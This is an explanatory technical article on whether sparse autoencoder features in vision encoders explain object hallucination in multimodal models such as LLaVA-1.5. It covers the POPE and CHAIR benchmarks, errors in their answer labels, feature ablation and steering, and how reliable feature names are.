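# Sparse features in vision encoders as an explanation of object hallucination in multimodal models

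## How a multimodal model reads an image, and how false objects are counted

A multimodal model takes an image and text as input and replies in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering a question about it. Object hallucination occurs when the model states that an object is in the image when it is not. Researchers described this error in captioning systems in 2018, and later models built on large language models still make it. One explanation is that the error starts in the vision encoder, the network that turns the image into lists of numbers. Researchers can check this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild such a list from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and some of them respond to things a person can name. If a fork feature is active on an image without a fork, the error may already be present in the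 encoder's output. The answer to whether such features predict, or even cause, false reports depends heavily on how one counts those reports.

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioning model that produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph of a meal with no fork. They compared this caption with the predictions of two simpler models. An image classifier, given only the photograph, predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model, given only the preceding words of the caption, ranked "fork" first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl". This suggests that the false fork came from the wording, but it doesn't prove this or show where inside the captioner the error arose. A system of another design could make an error on the same photograph for a different reason.

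### From patches to words

The captioner in that example was a small recurrent network, but most models studied now have three parts in a row: an encoder, a projector and a large language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type that many hallucination studies test. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. This version takes a picture at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The patches pass through 24 layers that mix information between them, so the vector for each patch comes to depend on the rest of the scene.

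The encoder outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, according to the sizes in *X-LLaVA* (2024). The model's designers choose which layer supplies these vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on the first LLaVA, considered the patch vectors from before and after the last layer, and the released configuration of LLaVA-1.5 uses the ones from before it. A dictionary trained on a layer other than the one the model uses describes vectors that the projector never receives in that form.

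The projector has only two layers. It converts each patch vector separately into a vector of the same width as the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter version. The language model then passes the 576 converted patches and the words of the question through its own layers as one sequence before it produces an answer. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 of these layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

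A false fork on the forkless table can arise in the encoder, the projector or the language model. The encoder may register a fork because the edge of a napkin yields patch vectors much like those of real cutlery, which gives the later stages bad input. The encoder's vectors may instead distinguish napkin from fork, but the projector maps both to nearly the same spot among the word vectors. Or the language model may receive correct information about the plate, broccoli and table, but infer a fork because plates and forks go together in its training text. This last tendency is usually called a language prior. The three causes can also combine, as when the encoder weakly registers a fork and the language model has a strong prior for one. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the three parts separately,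 while *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces many errors in short answers to the visual side.

A feature in the encoder could predict these errors or help cause them, and one does not imply the other. Suppose a feature responds to crowded table settings. It will predict false reports of forks, because a crowded table also leads the language model to expect a fork. But the model may still report those forks after the feature's activation is set to zero, an operation called ablation, in which case the feature did not cause the errors. A feature that is equally active on every picture can't predict which pictures will produce errors, yet ablating it might change many answers.

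Researchers usually score how well a detector predicts errors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random case with the error a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Even an AUROC of 1.0 doesn't show that a feature causes the error, which researchers can test only by intervening on the feature.

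### POPE and CHAIR

Most of the numbers in this field come from two benchmarks. The more common is POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 photographs in COCO, a collection in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a fork in the image?" Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

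The questions form three subsets of 3,000, each with the same 1,500 questions about present objects but a different way of choosing the absent ones. The random subset chooses them at random. The popular subset uses the most frequent objects in the collection that are missing from the picture. The adversarial subset uses the missing objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, so a question about a fork is likely if the picture shows a table with a knife and a cup but no fork.

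Li and colleagues made the adversarial choice because models often hallucinate objects that commonly appear alongside those in the picture. In photographs with a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with one. This tendency could come from a language prior or from the vision encoder. CLIP also learned from pictures in which forks lie next to plates, and an encoder that had absorbed this pattern would produce the same statistic.

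When a model is asked whether an object is in an image, a "yes" is a hit if the object is present and a false alarm if it is absent, and a "no" to a present object is a miss. Only false alarms count as object hallucination here, though Xu and colleagues also count misses. The yes/no answers agree with the captions models write, at least for the two models that Li and colleagues checked. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445.

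The older benchmark, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), works on captions directly. Rohrbach and colleagues defined two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The fork caption names two of the 80 COCO objects, broccoli and fork, one of which is not in the image. Its CHAIRi is 1/2, and it counts as one faulty caption in CHAIRs. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or a person mentioned it in a reference caption, because people use "table" for many things that COCO does not label "dining table".

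CHAIR scores depend a lot on caption length. Li and colleagues gave the first LLaVA two instructions with nearly the same meaning, asking for "a short caption" and "a brief description". With the second, the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP's share was under 4% with both instructions, but its captions averaged only about eight words. Xu and colleagues report that 50.8% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contain a false object and that 14.2% of the objects mentioned are false.

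Li and colleagues present POPE as the steadier measure. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 score stayed between 66.67% and 68.65%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, which is the share of "yes" answers that are right. The narrow range is weaker evidence of steadiness than it appears, because a model that always says "yes" has an F1 of 66.67% whatever the wording, and the first LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every subset. Liu and colleagues attribute this tendency to its training data, which lacked short answers. For LLaVA-1.5, they added question sets with short answers and an instruction to reply with a single word or phrase.

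### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from the COCO annotations, and some of these are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images and settle each case by consensus. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. These included scooters labelled as motorcycles and parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. In the adversarial subset, these rates rose to 2.2% and 7.3%. This is expected, since an object that usually accompanies the scene is more likely to be present, even if it is small or half hidden.

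Correcting the labels raised the hit rate of PaliGemma-3B, a small open model, from 77.3% to 86.7%, and that of PaliGemma2-10B from 78.5% to 88.5%. Many of their apparent misses were correct answers. But false alarms on the random subset nearly doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-8B's rose from 48 to 101, because a "yes" to the scooter now counts as a false alarm. On the adversarial subset, its false alarms fell from 346 to 302.

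Bad labels also distort the measurement of error detectors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that lets a multimodal agent stop after one look at the image when a score marks its answer as reliable. On POPE, 234 of these early answers were wrong by the official key. The corrected key counts 137 of them as right and drops 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. With one of the two underlying models, correcting the key alone raised the reliability score's AUROC from 80.5% to 89.6%. A study that scores encoder features against POPE's original labels could also underrate them, or could overrate them if the features share the annotators' confusions.

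### What accuracy leaves out

Most papers give POPE results as accuracy, which lumps misses and false alarms together. On balanced questions it is easy to pull them apart. Accuracy is then the average of the hit rate and the share of correct "no" answers, and the latter is one minus the false-alarm rate. Rearranged:

false-alarm rate = hit rate − (2 × accuracy − 1)

Xu and colleagues report accuracy and hit rate (which they call recall) for several untreated models. The last column below follows from the formula.

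| Model | POPE subset | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | random | 88.5% | 91.0% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | popular | 86.2% | 90.5% | 18.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | adversarial | 77.9% | 91.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | random | 88.4% | 77.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | popular | 87.5% | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adversarial | 86.4% | 77.8% | 5.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | adversarial | 86.3% | 90.5% | 17.9% |

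On the random subset LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL are level on accuracy, yet LLaVA-1.5 reports absent objects fourteen times as often. On the adversarial subset about four-fifths of LLaVA's errors are false alarms. For Qwen the proportion is under a fifth, and the rest are misses. Nor is a low false-alarm rate simply what one gets from a newer model. InternVL-3.5-4B matches Qwen's adversarial accuracy to within a tenth of a point with more than three times the false alarms. (Its figures for the random subset, 93.3% accuracy and 84.5% hits, would imply a negative false-alarm rate, so at least one of the two must be a misprint.)

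The distinction matters most when someone claims to have reduced hallucination. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to reduce hallucination, and its adversarial accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.7%. Its hit rate rose from 77.8% to 85.2%, but by the formula its false-alarm rate also rose, from 5.0% to 9.8%. The fine-tuned model was therefore more accurate overall but reported absent objects about twice as often. The same treatment cut LLaVA-1.5's false-alarm rate from 35.3% to 22.3%.

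The contrast between LLaVA and Qwen is uncertain, partly because an unknown share of Qwen's misses may be errors in the labels. Its hit rate of 77.8% is close to what the PaliGemma models had before Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels, and they did not test Qwen2.5-VL.

The other, more serious one concerns LLaVA's false alarms. Jing and colleagues also ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, with a language model from the same family, on the adversarial subset. They report 85.13% accuracy and an F1 of 83.88%, which together imply a hit rate of about 77% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%. These rates resemble Qwen's more than those the table gives for LLaVA. Liu and colleagues, who built LLaVA-1.5, report an adversarial F1 of 84.2% for the 7-billion version, close to this result and well above the 80.5% in Xu and colleagues' baseline. The 35% false-alarm rate may therefore be due as much to the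 test set-up as to the model.

One possible cause is the wording of the prompt. LLaVA-1.5's developers trained it to give short answers in response to a particular instruction, but *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, ends each POPE question with "Please answer yes or no" instead. Another possible cause is decoding, the rule for picking each output word. In Xu and colleagues' baseline, LLaVA's hit rate ranges from 90.5% to 91.1% across the three subsets, although the questions about present objects should be identical. A model that always picks the most likely word would not vary like that, so its answers may include some random sampling.

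Published accuracies on the random subset differ too. Xu and colleagues report 88.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while Jing and colleagues report 87.42% at that size and 91.33% for the 13-billion model. The highest figure is probably due to the number of questions rather than model size. All three POPE accuracies for the 13-billion model are multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test on 300 questions instead of 3,000, with a margin of error of about three points either way. Liu and colleagues found similar F1 scores for the two sizes, 87.3% for the smaller and 87.1% for the larger. Some papers also average over more questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, describes a version of POPE with 27,000 questions from three image collections.

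Recent models produce fewer and fewer false alarms to study. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 both score 100% on the object-existence questions of MME, another yes/no benchmark. On POPE, a study matching encoder features to Qwen2.5-VL's false alarms would have about 15 to work with in the random subset and about 75 in the adversarial one, before any correction of the labels. Neuhaus and Hein recommend DASH-B, a set with harder absent objects, as a complement to POPE.

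## How a sparse dictionary breaks down a vision encoder's activity

LLaVA-1.5's encoder describes each patch with 1,024 numbers, and a single number, or unit, responds to many unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows a unit in CLIP that responds strongly to pictures of both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mix of many units, and each unit takes part in many such mixes.

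If so, researchers have to look for directions instead of units. A linear probe can find the direction for forks, given labelled pictures with and without them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and learns thousands of directions at once. But nobody chooses what those directions stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards, usually from the images that activate each one most, and their labels may be wrong.

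### The equations

Take a patch vector x and a dictionary of n features. The autoencoder computes n activations z from x, and from these a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, w_k, and b is a fixed offset. The reconstruction is therefore the offset plus the direction of each active feature, multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimise

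loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_k

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, which drives most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses this version with one more offset in the encoder.

A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the K largest activations of each vector. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so K is an average, and a crowded patch can have more active features than a patch of blank wall. A single test image has no batch, so Pach and colleagues replace the batch limit with a fixed threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero. If the encoder represents a fork only weakly, the fork feature may be zero, leaving the evidence for the fork in the reconstruction error.

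The Matryoshka variant, named after the nested dolls, changes the loss. It sorts the features into nested groups and adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_(1..m)‖²

Here x̂_(1..m) is the reconstruction from the first m features only. In the dictionary of 65,536 features that Pach and colleagues used on LLaVA, the groups contain the first 4,096, 12,288, 28,672 and 65,536. The first 4,096 have to rebuild the vector on their own, which favours broad concepts, and the later ones can add detail. Pach and colleagues checked this on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, by measuring the deepest level of the taxonomic tree at which a feature's top images still share a branch. The average depth was 3.33 in the first of five groups, 2.92 in the second and 4.06 in the last, so later features tend to be more specific, but depth does not increase with every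 group.

### Does a feature respond to one kind of image?

Pach and colleagues answer this with a monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the feature responds to both:

MS = Σ a_i a_j s_ij ÷ Σ a_i a_j

The sums run over all pairs of images. Here a_i is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_ij is the similarity of images i and j, measured with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text. Suppose two fork pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and a dog picture has a similarity of 0 to both. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the forks and 0.1 on the dog scores 0.65. A feature equally active on all three scores 0.27, the unweighted average of the three similarities.

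To compare the score with human judgement, the authors showed people two grids, each with the 16 top images of one feature or unit, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected 1,000 comparisons from 71 people, with three answers to each. The majority answer agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 100% when the two scores differed by 0.8 or more, but only 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 82.8% figure gives equal weight to small and large differences, but most pairs of features in a real dictionary have fairly similar scores. People also judged only whether the images resembled each other. They did not judge whether a feature for forks, for example, responds to every fork or whether it also responds to other things.

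Raw units of CLIP score about 0.01, and the best features score close to 1. This contrast is less impressive than it looks. The paper's preprint gives an average of 0.0135 for raw units with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so practically every unit has the same score. The likely reason is that a raw unit has some value on every image. After rescaling, most images get a middling weight and the score comes out near the average similarity of random pairs, even if the unit's top images are all of one thing. Comparisons between dictionaries tell us more. These are for layer 22 of CLIP, with Matryoshka dictionaries and K = 20:

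| Features | Variance rebuilt | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 65.5% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 71.5% | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 16,384 | 75.4% | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 65,536 | 76.6% | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The smallest dictionary has no more features than the layer has units, so the improvement in scores doesn't depend on having more features. As the dictionary grows, the number of high-scoring features rises, but the average score eventually falls. A feature can score 1.00 only if the images that activate it are nearly identical, and a dictionary is meant to find broader concepts than that.

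Allowing fewer active features raises the scores but worsens the reconstruction. On the output of CLIP's last layer, the mean score was 0.37 with K = 1, 0.16 with K = 20 and 0.07 with K = 50, and the dictionaries reconstructed 31.3%, 66.8% and 74.9% of the variance, respectively. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise. The preprint says these dictionaries are 16 times as wide as the layer, but the K = 20 figures match those it reports for a dictionary of the same width as the layer.

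### Choices that limit what a dictionary can show

A dictionary can explain what reaches the language model only if it describes the projector's input vectors or those of an earlier layer. In their work on LLaVA, Pach and colleagues used layer 22. Counting from zero, this is the second-to-last of the 24 layers and the one whose vectors the projector takes as input. Edits at an earlier layer also reach the projector, but the layers in between mix the patches, so a change to one patch can spread to others.

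CLIP also computes one vector for the whole image, and the scores and reconstruction figures above come from dictionaries trained on that vector. LLaVA's projector receives only the patches, so the dictionary for LLaVA is a separate one, trained on two random patch vectors from each image. The table doesn't show how well this dictionary rebuilds its input, and there is reason to expect it to do worse. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that patch vectors in a smaller CLIP used 300 to 700 active features each, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in the language model GPT-2. The CLIP dictionaries in that paper were trained with a penalty instead of a fixed K. The count depends on the strength of the penalty, so it doesn't prove that 20 features are too few, but 20 features may leave out a good deal of what a patch contains.

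Most of these dictionaries are trained on ImageNet, where each picture has a single label, while the hallucination benchmarks use busier scenes from COCO. An autoencoder can fail badly on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP with SAE features to improve its classifications. On a set of bird photographs, the unexplained variance was about 1.93 times the total variance, worse than always guessing the average vector, and steering lowered accuracy by 2.95% and 5.84% in two tests. The method can skip steering on images whose reconstruction error is too high. A hallucination study could also check reconstruction error on its COCO images, particularly those with small objects at the edge of a table.

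Dictionary size also affects ablation, because a large dictionary may represent forks with several features. In one dictionary with 12,288 features, Pach and colleagues found only 20 pairs, out of about 75 million, that shared more than half of their combined top images. This rules out widespread duplication, but two fork features could still have different photographs of forks as their top images, and ablating one would leave the other active.

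One practical advantage of working in the encoder is that models with the same encoder can share a dictionary, as Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*.

### Editing one feature

To test what a feature does, researchers change it while the model is running. Stevens and colleagues encode the vector x into activations z, compute the reconstruction x̂ and save the error, e = x − x̂. They then change one activation, decode the edited list z′ and add the saved error back:

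x′ = W_dec z′ + b + e

In LLaVA, x′ would then go to the projector in place of x. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

x′ = x + (z′_k − z_k) w_k

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use this form in *From Activation to Intervention* because decoding the edited list directly would mix reconstruction errors into the edit. For an ablation, z′_k is zero, so the edit subtracts only the feature's own contribution, z_k w_k.

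A small example shows why the error matters. Suppose that a patch vector has four numbers, x = (2, 1, 0.5, 1), and that the offset is zero. The dictionary has three features:

- fork, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)
- plate, with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0)
- cloth, with direction (0, 0, 1, 0)

The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2 for fork, 1 for plate and 0.5 for cloth. With K = 2, it keeps the two largest, fork and plate. The reconstruction is 2 × fork + 1 × plate = (2, 1, 0, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 0.5, 1). The reconstruction captures 80% of the vector's squared length, about the same as the larger dictionaries in the table above.

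Suppose the rest of the model outputs "yes" to a question about a fork whenever the third and fourth numbers add up to more than 1. The fork feature then has no effect on the answer.

| Vector sent to the projector | Values | Third + fourth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 | yes |
| Fork ablated, error added back | (0.8, −0.6, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 | yes |
| Fork ablated, error dropped | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | no |
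| Nothing edited, error dropped | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | no |

A researcher who dropped the error would see the false fork disappear and wrongly conclude that the fork feature had caused it. In the last row, the answer changes even without an edit. Any study that sends reconstructions to the model needs this comparison.

Adding the error back restores whatever the dictionary missed, including any evidence of a fork. If the answer stays "yes" after the ablation, the ablated feature wasn't necessary for that answer, but the cause may still lie in the encoder.

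The harm from dropping the reconstruction error varies in a real model. *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced activations inside the language model of a multimodal system with SAE reconstructions. Replacing only the image-patch activations lowered accuracy on visual questions slightly, but replacing the text activations as well brought it close to chance. Even when average accuracy falls only slightly, many individual answers could have changed, and those changes are what matter in a study of hallucination.

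### Edits to classifiers and segmentation

Stevens and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on 100 million patch vectors from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from CLIP's output, with 79.9% accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, one dictionary feature responded to the blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, whose chest is gray instead of yellow.

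A second experiment used DINOv2 and a linear layer that assigns a label to every patch. Suppressing a sand feature on all patches changed the labels of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the labels elsewhere mostly unchanged. Suppressing a bed feature changed the label of the bedspread to "table". Removing a correct feature therefore produced an object that wasn't there, so a false object need not come from a feature for that object. However, the linear layer has to give every patch some label, while a language model can leave the bed out.

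These edits add back the error and have the expected effects, which is good evidence that the features influence the output. But the authors found the features by hand in an interactive tool and present the results as examples. They don't report how often the edits work for a random sample of features, and none of the edited models produces free text.

They also compared the two encoders. CLIP had a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana beach, and another that responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They found no equivalents in DINOv2 and attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. This is relevant to hallucination because, if CLIP groups images by theme, one of its features could respond to "dining" in general and be active on a table without a fork.

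### Steering LLaVA through its encoder

Pach and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model. They inserted their dictionary of 65,536 patch features between its encoder and projector and set one feature to a chosen value α on every patch, leaving the language model and the prompt unchanged. Given a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote about pencils once they raised a pencil feature far enough. When they lowered a knife feature below zero, it first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while still describing the strawberries.

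In a broader test of 100 features, the researchers raised each one and gave LLaVA ten unrelated writing tasks, then lowered it and asked for image descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged the results. The comparison method, difference-in-means, steers along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

| Outcome | SAE feature | Difference-in-means |
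|---|---|---|
| Raised: concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Raised: reply still follows the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Raised: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Lowered: concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Lowered: unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Lowered: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

Using the SAE features to insert or remove a concept disturbs less of everything else than the simpler method does, which is necessary for a causal test, but it is no better at changing the concept itself. Only about half of the attempts succeeded at both changing the concept and limiting the disturbance.

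The researchers also gave LLaVA a white image and asked, "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word," while fixing each of 1,000 features in turn at α = 100. The CLIP similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259, an increase of 22%. That increase is about half the gap between the average for random pairs of images and class names (0.185) and the average for correct pairs (0.283). Steering ten features on 1,000 ordinary photographs gave a similar result.

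Many features do little when steered. Joseph and colleagues counted 1,322 of 12,000 features in a late layer of their CLIP as steerable, meaning that changing the feature clearly shifted CLIP's own choice among several thousand words. Pach and colleagues also mention features with no clear effect on LLaVA, and a golden retriever feature that could make it write about any dog. If ablating a feature doesn't remove a false report, the feature may be one that has little effect when steered.

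The white-image experiment in effect induced an object hallucination on purpose. It shows that changing the encoder's output alone can make LLaVA name something that isn't in the picture. But the conditions were far from natural. Lyu and colleagues trained a dictionary with the same settings, and its camera feature had an activation of 10.6 on a slightly noisy photograph of a camera. If the two dictionaries have similar scales, α = 100 is roughly ten times the activation that a clearly visible object produces, and the white-image experiment applied it to all 576 patches. The description of that experiment's method also doesn't mention adding back the reconstruction error, so the reconstruction itself may have caused some of the changes.

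None of this shows that such features cause LLaVA to report nonexistent forks when no one has altered its features. Showing that would require finding a fork feature active at its natural strength in pictures where the model falsely reports a fork, and then removing the false report by ablating the feature. Pach and colleagues did not examine these natural errors, but Lyu and colleagues did. They try to reduce them with contrastive neuron steering, a method that changes the encoder's features.

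## Whether a feature labelled with an object's name tracks that object

The claim that a dog, tennis-ball or fork feature explains a false report of that object depends on the feature's name being accurate. Researchers usually choose the name by looking at the ten or twenty images that activate the feature most, which show what it responds to at its strongest. But a fork feature may be only weakly active on an image of a table without a fork, and the top images are little evidence of what causes weak activations.

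Gu and colleagues measured how well this kind of evidence predicts a feature's behaviour on new images. They used two recent encoders and four image collections, and for each feature they chose pairs of similar images, one of which activated it far more than the other. A language model then guessed which image had the higher activation, so chance is 50%. Given a written description of the feature, it was right 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the encoder and collection. Given the images that activated the feature most, it did slightly better, at 61% to 75%. Adding images with low activation raised this to 68% to 77%, so the images that people usually ignore when naming a feature are informative. The test did not cover weak activation, because the two images in each pair differed strongly in how much they activated the feature.

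Gu and colleagues also edited features and decoded the edited patch vectors into pictures. The images that activated one feature most strongly showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could have stood for the tail's colour, its pose or a bird in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which suggests that it stands for colour. Such pictures improved the guesses in seven of eight settings, by at most 1.8 percentage points. However, edits to patch features moved the monitored activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Either the features or the picture decoder could be at fault.

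### Four readings of a fork feature

Suppose that the top images of a feature all show forks on laid tables. The feature may respond to forks, to cutlery in general, to laid tables or to shiny metal. Each reading predicts a different pattern of activation:

| Image | Fork | Cutlery | Laid table | Shiny metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid table with a steel fork | active | active | active | active |
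| Steel fork on a carpet | active | active | zero | active |
| Laid table with a steel knife, no fork | zero | active | active | active |
| Laid table with plates only | zero | zero | active | zero |
| Steel kettle on a shelf | zero | zero | zero | active |

All four readings fit a laid table with a fork, so top-activating images of that kind can't show which reading is correct. Laid tables without forks are the most useful for studying hallucination, because models tend to report forks where forks usually occur. If the feature stands for laid tables, its activation on a table without a fork is correct, but a researcher who had named it "fork" would conclude that the encoder had made a mistake.

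### Why striking cases are easy to find

Even a good fork feature will sometimes be active when there is no fork. Suppose 100 of 300 photographs of tables contain a fork, and the feature is active on 90 of these and on 20 of the other 200. It is a fairly good detector, but 20 of its 110 activations, or 18%, are on tables without a fork.

Someone looking for pictures in which the fork feature is active but no fork is present therefore has 20 to choose from. Suppose the multimodal model falsely reports a fork on 30 of the 200 forkless tables, for reasons unrelated to the feature. By chance alone, about three pictures will combine a false report with an active fork feature, which is enough for a convincing figure in a paper. Comparing the rates of false reports with and without the feature active is more useful. Here both rates are 15%, so the feature does not help predict false reports.

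The 18% also depends on how common forks are. If only 10 of the 300 tables had a fork and the feature were just as accurate, it would be active on 9 tables with a fork and 29 without, so 76% of its activations would be on tables without a fork.

### Tests against human annotations

Researchers can check a feature's name against labels that people have given to images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using the 80 object labels of COCO and 312 attributes of birds. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 and counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero. For each label, they looked for the single feature whose active images best matched the labelled ones, and for the best-matching set of up to three features. The sets matched better than single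 features, but on the bird attributes they still did much worse than a linear probe, so the encoder held information that no small group of features isolated.

A feature can match a label because of the object's usual surroundings. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator erase one kind of object from COCO photographs and leave the rest of the scene alone. They generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534 after checking them by eye, an average of 32 per object category. These pairs are close to what the fork question needs, which is the same table with and without its fork. The score is

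removal score = share of pairs where the matched features switch off − share where they switch on

A perfect fork feature would score 1 on forks. A laid-table feature would score about 0, since the table is still there.

Trained dictionaries scored above untrained ones, which scored near zero. On COCO, the label match improved as dictionaries grew to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off, but the removal score of two common types, TopK and BatchTopK, fell beyond that size. Across all the dictionaries, the correlation between the two measures was near zero for sets of features and negative for single features. A feature can therefore match "fork" well on ordinary photographs and still be active after the fork is removed. In a hallucination study, such a feature would make the encoder appear to register forks that aren't there.

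It is unclear how far this applies to LLaVA. Pach and colleagues used a dictionary there sixteen times as large as the largest one here, so the decline could be worse. But their dictionary describes patches, while Klotz and colleagues used the whole-image vector. Klotz and colleagues also set their cut-off at zero, so a faint activation counts the same as a strong one.

Many studies avoid the cost of annotation by using scores that need no labels, but these are poor substitutes. Klotz and colleagues found that one such score, the monosemanticity score, hardly differed between trained dictionaries, untrained dictionaries and random activations. However, they averaged it over all features, which it was not designed for.

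*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the monosemanticity score with an automated test of labels on 27 combinations of dictionary, encoder and image collection. In the automated test, a language model names a feature from captions of its top images and then predicts its activation on other images. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and was unrelated to the monosemanticity score. Sixteen people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. This comparison used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. Two of the three dictionary types were barely sparse, with about half of all features active in one and a fifth in the other. The third had under 1% active, but its average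 correlations were still only 0.28 to 0.43.

### One object, several features

Some mismatches between labels and objects come from how dictionaries learn. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides one concept among several features, such as one for forks on plates and another for forks in hands. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases that more specific features cover. A cutlery feature might be zero on forks because a fork feature already accounts for them. The dictionary can also merge things that often occur together, so that plates, glasses and forks share one feature.

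Feature splitting, absorption and merging can all mislead a study of hallucination. Splitting weakens the effect of ablating any single fork feature. With absorption, a cutlery feature at zero doesn't show that the encoder found no cutlery. Merging produces "fork" features that are active on any laid table. When Klotz and colleagues allowed sets of up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and most of the rest used between six and ten.

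Splitting also occurs within a single picture. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show features that are inactive on some patches inside the object they are supposed to cover. They attribute this partly to the loss function, which handles each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of a picture would not change the loss, so training does not favour a feature that covers a whole fork over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

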